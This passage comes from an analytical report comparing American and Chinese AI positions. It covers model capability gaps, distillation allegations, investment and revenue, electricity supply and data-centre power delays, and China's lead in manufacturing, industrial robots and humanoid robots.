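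That lead didn't last long. Five months after the announcement, Anthropic's researchers reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also showed strong cyber abilities in their tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

### How China stays close with less compute

American data centres have received about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese ones since 2022. World production of AI compute is growing about 2.5 times a year, so a sevenfold increase takes roughly two years. If compute alone determined model quality, Chinese models would be about two years behind American ones. The measured gap is much smaller, so other factors must offset most of China's disadvantage in compute.

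One reason is that matching an existing model gets cheaper with time. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. At that average pace, costs fall sevenfold in about eight months, which is also CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek's lag. The match may be a coincidence, because the Stanford estimate covers the cost of running a model, not training one. But the fall in costs illustrates how a developer with far fewer chips can reach a given level months later.

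Chinese researchers have also worked on getting more out of limited compute. Jin and colleagues found that after the American chip controls of 2022, China's research shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules.

Another explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower gets worked examples of good answers without paying for all the experiments that produced them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that US investigators found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected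 Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

It is unclear how much distillation contributes. In a simulated attack on a company network, run as a joint American and British test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi's weak hacking results as support for a White House adviser's charge that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. GLM-5.3 is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public. Z.ai could still have learned from other American models, but it must have done much of the work itself.

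Distillation also tends to keep the follower behind, because it can start only once the leader's model is available. If American companies block it, the gap could widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

A small gap at release also doesn't show how many people a company can serve. Training happens once, but every answer uses more compute. If two countries had equally good models and one had seven times as many chips, that country could answer about seven times as many requests, or let its models work about seven times as long on each problem. CAISI ran the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on rented Nvidia chips, including the B200, so its scores show how well the models work on good chips, which Chinese companies have trouble getting in large numbers.

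### Investment, capital spending and revenue

Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to CIW. These figures omit China's state investment funds, which by one estimate put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. CIW concludes that the gap in total funding is considerably smaller than the gap in private investment.

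Counting the funds' $184 billion still leaves the United States well ahead. Spread evenly over 24 years, that is about $7.7 billion a year. Adding this to China's private investment in 2025 gives about $20 billion, and the United States still leads by 14 to 1. The funds probably invested more in later years, but even if they had invested the entire $184 billion in 2025, China's total would have been well below America's.

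Neither country's figure includes most of what established companies spend on data centres out of their own revenue. Chip output gives a rough idea of the scale of that spending. Multiplying Epoch AI's chip forecasts for 2026 by the price it assumes for one recent chip from each company gives about $236 billion for Nvidia and $30 billion for Huawei. These totals differ from American and Chinese capital spending because Nvidia sells worldwide, Chinese companies also use foreign chips, and the totals leave out buildings, power equipment and Google's own chips. Still, the ratio of about 8 to 1 suggests that including large companies' spending narrows the American lead in capital but does not come close to closing it.

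Chinese developers can also raise money on the stock market. Investors valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By July, they expected enough growth to value it at about $65 billion, roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million.

AI firms can use revenue to buy more chips without finding new investors. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The Chinese total includes revenue from consumer apps, access to models, work for businesses and governments, and licences, as well as indirect revenue through cloud services and advertising. The gap between the countries is probably wider, because the American total leaves out Google, Microsoft and others.

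Low prices are part of the reason. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. And a company that gives away a model's weights earns nothing when customers run the model on their own servers.

### The reach of Chinese open-weight models

China leads in open-weight models. Raschka found that on 3 December the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than China's Kimi. Ergo came out only on 1 December, so for most of 2026 American businesses that wanted a strong model to download and adapt had even less reason to choose an American one.

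Many of them chose Chinese models, according to the November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so this use does not appear in revenue figures.

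The committees' evidence on individual companies comes mainly from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It shows that some large American businesses rely on Chinese models, but not how common this is. Jin and colleagues looked more broadly and found that Chinese and American researchers used Chinese open models at similar rates. Developers in both countries also adopted the models quickly, though growth levelled off earlier in the United States. American patents rarely mention these models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use them in products but avoid naming them in legal documents.

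Adoption of Chinese models is spreading elsewhere too. The Indian company Sarvam has started selling them, but Cursor may drop them because of the political risk, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*.

The two Republican committee chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want the government to support American open-weight models and bar Chinese ones from federal contract work. The comparison with Huawei has limits, because replacing a model can take substantial work but much less than rebuilding a telephone network. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had built into a larger system could take six months.

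A downloaded model also gives its developer little control over the user. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers or see the data it processes. China's influence depends more on whether foreign companies need the next version. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If it did, American companies could keep the versions they already have, but those would soon fall behind newer models.

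## How large is China's lead in electricity, and does power limit American AI?

China generates about 2.3 times as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added about ten times as much generating capacity. Trouble getting power has delayed some American data centres, but the United States added a record amount of data-centre capacity in 2025 and will probably add more in 2026.

### Generation, capacity and new plants

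| | China | United States | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10,600 terawatt-hours | 4,528 terawatt-hours | 2.3 times |
| Installed capacity | 3,890 gigawatts | 1,251 gigawatts | 3.1 times |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 gigawatts | 53 gigawatts | 10 times |

The American generation figure includes rooftop solar and comes from Richter (2026), *WHOOSH Goes Demand for Electricity. US Power Generation by Source in 2025*. Comparing it with China's consumption instead gives almost the same ratio. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) puts that consumption at 10,368 terawatt-hours.

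The figure for China's installed capacity comes from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), and the American figure from OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). Their ratio is higher than the 2.5 in the University of Washington essay, probably because the essay used older figures. China's capacity grew by 16 percent in 2025.

The tenfold figure may understate China's lead in new capacity. The American total, from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), includes 15 gigawatts of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. China's total seems to exclude batteries. The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) lists 315 gigawatts of solar, 119 of wind and about 93 of coal and gas, which leaves only 16 gigawatts for everything else, including hydropower and nuclear. Without batteries,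 the United States added 38 gigawatts, and China's lead is about 14 times. However, the EIA counts only large plants, so its figure omits new rooftop panels.

American developers plan to add a record 86 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. China reportedly aims to add another 1,500 gigawatts by 2030, or about 300 a year. That is well below its 2025 pace but still more than three times the American plan.

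### What the capacity figures hide

Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 percent of its output that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). These shares imply that the average wind or solar plant produced about 16 percent of what it would have at full power all year. At that rate, the 434 gigawatts of wind and solar that China added in 2025 will produce as much electricity as 71 gigawatts of plants running nonstop. That is more than twice the 31 gigawatts that all American data centres needed in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026).

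Most of China's new electricity supply goes to users other than AI. Consumption rose by 5 percent in 2025, or about 490 terawatt-hours, and S&P Global attributes the growth mainly to services and households. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.82 million H100-equivalents inside China. At the world average of two-thirds of a kilowatt each, they would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips themselves (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so the total might be 3 gigawatts. Even if Chinese chips needed three times the world average power for the same computing, AI would use less than 1 percent of China's electricity.

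Many of China's coal plants stand idle part of the time. Across all large power plants, average output in 2025 equalled 3,119 hours at full power, or 36 percent of the year, down 312 hours from 2024, according to Grengy Solar's *China Adds 315 GW Of Solar in 2025*. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, expects the new coal and gas plants to reduce utilisation sharply. Idle plants are expensive for their owners, but they give China a reserve that could supply new data centres without further construction. David Fishman, a specialist on Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that the supply of power for AI isn't in question in China.

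Much of China's spare wind and solar power is in western provinces, thousands of kilometres from the big coastal cities, which makes it less useful. Beijing's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which began in 2022, tries to solve this by putting data centres near the power, with mixed results. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the data centres built in the rush ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that the government wanted to create a network to sell their unused compute. Cheap power did not attract enough customers to fill the data centres, partly because long distances slow the response to users on the coast.

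### How an American data centre gets power

A developer first finds a site and asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers then simulate the grid at peak demand, in what is called a system impact study, to see whether the new data centre would overload any lines or equipment. If it would, the developer gets a cost estimate for upgrades and decides whether to continue. The grid operator then works out how to make the physical connection and gives a second estimate. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building.

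New power plants go through a similar process in a separate queue. Both queues move slowly, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, because grid operators mostly take requests in the order they arrive and charge little for them, so developers file speculative requests or apply for the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of all requests made since 2000. When a project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for projects behind it, because those studies were based on the first project paying for certain upgrades. One wind farm was already operating when a new study raised its share of the upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million.

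The table shows how long the main steps take.

| Step | Recent wait |
|---|---|
| Connecting a power plant to the grid | 60 months (median, 2025) |
| Connecting a data centre to the grid | 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas |
| Getting certain transformer parts | 3–5 years |
| Getting a new gas turbine from GE Vernova | Delivery in 2031 if reserved in July 2026 |
| Building the data centre | 18–24 months after permits |

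The business association Advanced Energy United (2026) reports the wait for power plants, which is up from 20 months in 2005. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the waits for data centres and transformer parts. The turbine date is from *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), and the construction time is from Goldman Sachs. A developer can order equipment while waiting for a connection, so adding these times together would overstate the total wait.

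Too little generation, the first possible cause of delay, is a regional problem. In 2024, 42 percent of the capacity on Texas's main grid went unused half the time. But in 2025 PJM, which runs the country's largest grid, from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, could not buy enough future capacity to meet expected demand. Transmission is another constraint, because operators have to run expensive local plants where there are too few lines to bring in cheap power. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost American grids $11.5 billion in 2023.

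Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that the queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid shrank by 3.5 percent in the first half of 2026, to 1,919 gigawatts, and that waits became shorter. Many requests to connect data centres are still speculative. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing over 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues think 311 gigawatts of this is for data centres that nobody will build.

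Developers also need local consent, which has become harder to get as power bills have risen. PJM's suppliers paid $14.7 billion at auction in 2025 to secure enough capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Data centres' contribution to higher prices is uncertain. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor's estimate that they caused up to a quarter of the 76 percent rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026, but some observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to pause data-centre construction. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it.

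### The case that power will cap American AI

OpenAI made the best-known version of this argument when it warned that an "electron gap" put American leadership at risk, because China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. In a letter to the White House, OpenAI (2025) asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it wants faster permits for its own data centres. The country could come close to the target while adding much less generating capacity, since 24 of the 86 gigawatts that American developers plan for 2026 are batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it.

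Others agree that power is the main problem. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the binding constraint on American compute. Goldman Sachs, quoted in Fortune, describes a "critical bottleneck" because AI's demand for power is growing faster than grids, which take about a decade to develop. Elon Musk said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the world might soon make more AI chips than it could turn on, except in China. The newsletter ruima cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that his company is short of power rather than chips.

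The argument rests on chip production being able to grow faster than the supply of power. Nvidia can greatly raise its output in a year or two, while a new transmission line or large gas plant takes longer to build. A chip without electricity can't run, and it loses value as better chips come out. If chip production keeps growing faster than the power supply, buying more chips will eventually stop adding compute.

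Recent forecasts lend this some support. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 41 gigawatts in 2026, 10 more than the year before, and 66 in 2027, a further increase of 25. Developers plan to add 43.4 gigawatts of large solar plants and 6.3 gigawatts of gas in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) suggests dividing solar capacity by five and counting about 80 percent of gas capacity as reliable at peak demand. By that method, the new plants could support about 14 gigawatts of data centres, enough for the increase in 2026 but well short of the increase in 2027. Wind and batteries would help, but other users need new power too, and some old plants will close.

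Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that people overrate the problem. American generation barely grew for decades because demand barely grew, so the slow growth doesn't show that the country can't build more. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices also stayed roughly flat for about 20 years. They would have risen if the country had wanted more power but couldn't build it. Epoch AI expects power shortages to delay data centres by months rather than years, mainly because AI companies can afford faster alternatives.

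### How much electricity adds to the cost

A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. Epoch AI uses $30 billion as a rough cost of building one, including chips. Spread evenly over five years, that is $6 billion a year. The table adds the electricity bill at different prices to that annual cost and excludes interest, staff and repairs.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Annual electricity bill | Share of total cost |
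|---|---|---|
| 5.6 cents (subsidised, western China) | $0.49 billion | 8% |
| 9.1 cents (average for American industry) | $0.80 billion | 12% |
| 16 cents (average for American households) | $1.40 billion | 19% |
| 27.3 cents (three times the American industrial price) | $2.39 billion | 28% |

The first two prices come from a November 2025 Financial Times report on Chinese subsidies for data centres that use domestic chips. Paying the subsidised Chinese price instead of the American industrial price would save about $300 million a year, or less than 5 percent of the total cost. Tripling the American price would raise the total by 23 percent, which is a lot of money but probably wouldn't stop a company that expects large profits from AI. Electricity's share of the total depends on how long the equipment lasts, and at 9.1 cents it would be about 18 percent if the data centre ran for eight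 years without new chips.

Electricity's small share of costs also helps explain why cheap power doesn't make China the cheaper place to run AI. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that American data centres provide more computing for the money than Chinese ones, although China would come extremely close in raw performance if it had unrestricted access to Nvidia's H200.

A year's wait for power can cost a data centre much more than a year's electricity. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost at most $80 million a year. Paying double for electricity for six years would therefore cost the owner less than opening a year late.

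### Gas on site, batteries and flexible demand

Data centres most often get around grid limits by burning natural gas on site. When xAI, Musk's AI company, opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. But University of Tennessee researchers found that nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked after the turbines arrived.

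AI companies often choose small turbines derived from jet engines. These take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for a large combined-cycle plant, which uses its waste heat to generate more electricity. Some of the small turbines cost over 50 percent more.

Turbines have become harder to get since Epoch AI published its argument in December 2025. Orders at GE Vernova, one of the three largest manufacturers, then extended into 2028. Martucci reports that by July 2026 the company had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031. Even at the 24 gigawatts a year it plans to reach by 2028, GE Vernova would need almost five years to clear that backlog. AI companies can try to buy other customers' places in the queue, but this moves the shortage to those customers.

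Batteries are easier to buy, and American developers plan to add 24 gigawatts of them in 2026. Most run down after a few hours, though, so they can cover a short peak in demand but not several cloudy days. A solar-powered data centre that runs around the clock still needs a grid connection or a gas plant as backup.

Flexible demand could in theory provide more power than either. Utilities build grids for a few very hot or cold days, so they have spare capacity most of the time. If data centres agreed to use less power at peak times, utilities could connect more of them without building as many new plants and lines. Epoch AI cites a study which found that cutting data centres' annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, through partial cuts spread over about 85 hours a year, would make room for about 76 gigawatts of new demand. Cutting 1 percent would make room for 126 gigawatts.

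Google has agreed to reduce its electricity use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee, and Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* also recommends flexible demand. But nobody has tried flexible demand on anything like this scale. When PJM proposed making cuts compulsory if too few data centres volunteered, technology companies objected. As Ostrovsky points out, data centres would already be doing this widely if it were easy.

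Few data centres operate entirely off the grid. Latitude Media (2026) reports that only 3 percent of the large projects due worldwide in 2026 planned to rely solely on their own power, while more than half planned to use the grid. Several of the biggest projects combine grid and on-site power. On-site generation is therefore mostly a way to power data centres until they get a full grid connection.

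### What delayed projects in 2026

In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the large data centres due worldwide that year would be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. Up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts Sightline counted showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). News outlets soon turned the forecast into a claim that half of American data centres faced delay or cancellation.

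Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis dispute this, arguing that Sightline counted many announcements from inexperienced developers who had no equipment on order and no realistic chance of opening in 2026. Sightline also found only about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, while satellite images showed more than that at sites belonging to just two of the largest cloud companies. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that other firms build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it has a reason to criticise rival ones, but it gives specific examples of projects that had little behind them beyond press releases.

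Judging by Goldman Sachs' figures, data centre delays seem to be getting more common without stopping growth. In the past, about 72 percent of data centres due within a year opened on time. The bank expects around 60 percent of the capacity due in the next year to open on time, and 50 percent over two years. Allowing for these delays, it still forecasts that 13.6 gigawatts will open in 2026, compared with 8.5 in 2025 and 6.4 in 2024. Only 2.2 gigawatts opened in the first quarter, so the forecast depends on much faster openings in the rest of the year.

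Power is only one cause of the delays. Goldman Sachs finds that shortages of equipment and labour are the most common. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports on a satellite analysis of the sites and cites shortages of workers and materials. The companies deny being behind schedule. Martucci (2026) adds local opposition in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. These causes overlap, because a data centre waiting for a transformer is short of both equipment and power. Some American developers have quietly turned to Chinese suppliers for such parts.

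Individual projects have been delayed for different reasons. The cloud company Nebius planned to have 100 megawatts running in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had only about 25, because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling equipment took longer than expected. Core Scientific blamed delays in Denton, Texas, on permits, weather, construction problems and a redesign for new Nvidia chips.

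Power was the main obstacle at a New Mexico campus of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The developers planned to generate electricity on site with two gas plants, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials found that one plant could emit up to 521 tons. In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons but still needed gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. Oracle warned its partners in September that power might come late but kept its original schedule, according to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*.

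The same Korean article, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that at least 47 large American projects were delayed, were withdrawn or had failed to win approval between January and mid-October 2026. It lists difficulty raising money as an obstacle, along with power and permits. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell by 23.6 percent in one week, and some data-centre companies postponed going public. A developer that cannot borrow won't finish its data centre even if power is available.

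The November midterm elections put 191 gigawatts of planned data centres at new political risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia reported in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026). That is at least four times the total US data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, so developers would probably never have built much of it anyway.

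## What do China's factories, robots and engineers add to its AI position?

China accounts for almost 30 percent of the world's manufacturing, and in 2025 it installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. This helps China make most AI hardware other than advanced chips, and gives it more places to use AI. But most factory robots repeat fixed movements without modern AI, and few of the humanoid robots China sells work in factories yet. China also trains far more engineers than the United States, but the two countries are much closer in top AI researchers.

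### Manufacturing

Economists usually compare countries' manufacturing by value added, which is the value of what factories produce minus the cost of the materials and parts they buy. By this measure, China accounts for about 28 percent of the world total and the United States about 17 percent, according to World Bank data cited in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). In 2004 the United States had 22 percent and China less than 10. Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower* reports United Nations data for 2023 in which China has 29 percent and a lead of almost 12 percentage points. *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world* (Lyu and Chen, 2026), a commentary from China's state news agency, puts the Chinese share for 2025 at nearly 30 percent.

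Manufacturing also makes up a larger share of China's economy, at 27 percent of output in 2023 compared with just over 10 percent in the United States. If AI raised manufacturing value added by a tenth in both countries, China's economy would grow by about 2.7 percent and America's by about 1 percent. The United States has more to gain from AI that does office work.

China makes much of the hardware that AI needs apart from chips. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that China made more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide. Mobile robots and data centres both use batteries. Chinese companies also make electrical transformers, including some for American data centres. China builds its own servers, but an AI server is of little use without good chips. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn assemble most of the servers that contain Nvidia chips.

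China is weakest in products that are very hard to make with the necessary precision, such as advanced lithography machines, AI processors and high-bandwidth memory. It also trails in large gas turbines, but this matters less because China gets most of its reliable power from coal.

China's main advantage in robot parts is price. Morgan Stanley estimates that local parts helped make Chinese humanoid robots at least 20 percent cheaper than foreign ones on average, as Chan Ho-Him (2026) reports in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*. China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026) repeats a claim that China now supplies over 90 percent of the key parts in its humanoids. It is unclear whether this is a share of the number of parts or of their value, and the remaining parts may be the hardest to replace.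 For example, Unitree, one of China's two largest humanoid makers, has sold a research version of its G1 robot with an Nvidia computer inside.

### Industrial robots

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024 and 59 percent of the world total, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The United States installed almost 38,500 and overtook Japan to become the second-largest market. The table compares the IFR's earlier figures for China, taken from China Daily (2025), with the American ones.

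| | China | United States | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots installed in 2024 | 295,000 | 34,200 | 8.6 times |
| Robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9.2 times |
| Robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 | 5.1 times |

IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts China's stock of robots at about 4.5 times that of Japan, which has the world's second-largest. China's lead is even larger in yearly installations, so its lead in total stock is still growing.

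Robots per worker is a less reliable measure, because the International Federation of Robotics has reversed its ranking of the two countries. It now ranks the United States ahead of China, and it counted 204 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in North America and 131 in Asia in 2024. Its ranking two years earlier, based on 2023 data, put China third in the world with 470 robots per 10,000 workers and the United States behind it with 295.

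The likely explanation is a change in the number of workers. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 robots per 10,000 workers implies only about 37 million manufacturing workers. Most estimates are around 100 million or more, which would bring the density below 180. China has far more robots than the United States, but also so many workers that its factories are probably less automated on average.

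China's electronics industry installed 96,400 industrial robots in 2025, car factories installed 78,900, and metal and machinery companies installed 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese suppliers provided 55 percent of all the robots installed, down from 57 percent in 2024 because foreign suppliers' installations grew faster. So China's lead in using robots is larger than its lead in making them.

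Few of these machines use the kind of AI that the United States and China are competing over. A typical industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor. An engineer programs a series of positions, and the arm moves through them thousands of times a day, welding the same seam or lifting the same part. If a part arrives in the wrong place, a simple arm will miss it. Newer systems use cameras and machine learning to find parts, but the IFR's headline figures don't separate them from the rest.

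The body workshop at Xiaomi's electric-car factory in Beijing has over 700 robots for welding, riveting and gluing, and Xiaomi says it has automated 91 percent of the assembly process, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Sigmalive's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*. Xiaomi is now training humanoid robots to do some of the remaining work, such as installing nuts.

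China's installed robots are therefore better evidence of its ability to automate than of its use of AI. The robots still help China adopt AI, because a factory that has them also has technicians who can maintain them, suppliers nearby and production lines designed around machines. Adding a camera and better software to an existing robot arm may be easier than automating a workshop that has never had a robot.

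### Humanoid robots

China makes nearly all of the world's humanoid robots, some of which have wheels instead of legs. Estimates of how many were shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 worldwide, while Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites a count by the research firm IDC of nearly 25,000, 95 percent of them from Chinese companies. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a Chinese industry group's claim of over 40,000 from China alone.

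The industry group didn't disclose how it counted, but it may be using a broader definition of a humanoid. Differences between the number of robots built, shipped and sold could explain some of the disagreement, but not a twofold gap. Liao notes that Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215. These numbers differ by less than 10 percent.

Counterpoint also estimated what share of the robots buyers put to each use, and Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026) reports the shares. The numbers of robots in the table are these shares multiplied by a total of 22,000.

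| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Producing data and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

About 3,900 of the humanoids shipped in those six months were therefore for factories and warehouses. China installs that many ordinary industrial robots in about four days. Probably fewer than 3,900 of the humanoids are doing useful work, because many are on trial.

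Humanoids also do other paid work. Companies rent dancing robots for events at $440 to $600 a day, down from about $1,500 last year. Galbot, a Chinese manufacturer, has robots in pharmacies in more than two dozen cities, where they take about a minute to pick each medicine from the shelves. There is no separate count of robots that earn money and those that only demonstrate what they can do.

Research firms also classify the uses differently. IDC found that about 69 percent of humanoids went to places such as laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 84 percent a year earlier. TechNode's source puts over 70 percent in "industrial and commercial" use. The findings may be compatible, because a robot rented out to dance at a shop opening is in commercial use.

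### How well humanoids do factory work

Humanoid robots are still much slower than people on most factory tasks. A staff member at a training centre in the southern city of Liuzhou told Reuters that the robots there worked at about 20 percent of a person's speed or output on simple tasks, and might catch up in two to three years. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said his company's robots in car factories do only simple assembly, less efficiently than people, and need retraining for each new task.

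Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing equipment, estimates that its humanoid robot is 20 to 30 percent as efficient as a human worker, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). In one demonstration, the robot took ten seconds to move a piece of fabric onto a table. But Aitu says the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

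Both claims can be true if the robot is cheap and works long hours. Running around the clock, it would do 60 to 90 percent of the work of one person on an eight-hour shift. Over 18 months, that work is worth 11 to 16 months of one worker's wages, so the robot, including electricity and repairs, would have to cost no more than that. If it worked only one shift a day, the limit would fall to about five months' wages.

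Humanoids do better when engineers set them up for a single task. The maker of a robot called the G2 says it cut threads into holes in as little as 12.9 seconds on a line making seat-belt parts, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. In another trial, the maker says, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. A conventional robot arm might do the same job for less money. Geely, which tested humanoids at one of its car factories, told Reuters that robot arms and automated vehicles still handle all the key tasks on its active assembly line.

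Much of the demand for humanoid robots comes from the Chinese state. Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 public purchases and found that governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. IDC put worldwide humanoid revenue at about $740 million for the same period, so government purchases were equivalent to nearly a third of the market, though they included training equipment as well as robots. State-owned companies add to this demand. State Grid, the electricity company, plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs.

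These purchases help manufacturers expand before private customers are ready to buy, but they also make shipments a poor measure of how useful the robots are. China has more than 150 humanoid robot companies, and its economic planning agency warned in November 2025 that companies were entering the industry before the technology had matured.

Private orders may soon provide a better test of whether humanoids are useful in factories. The carmaker BYD plans to put over 20,000 of its own humanoids into its factories in 2026, and the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology has ordered 2,000. BYD's plan alone is about five times the number of humanoids that went to factories and warehouses worldwide in the first half of the year, as estimated from Counterpoint's shares. If BYD carries out the plan and keeps the robots working, humanoids will have become useful in factories sooner than most of this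 evidence suggests.

### Do more robots lead to better robots?

Supporters of China's approach expect its lead in robots to reinforce itself. The data that working robots collect should make the next ones more useful, so customers buy more of them. Larger orders then lower the cost of parts, which attracts more customers.

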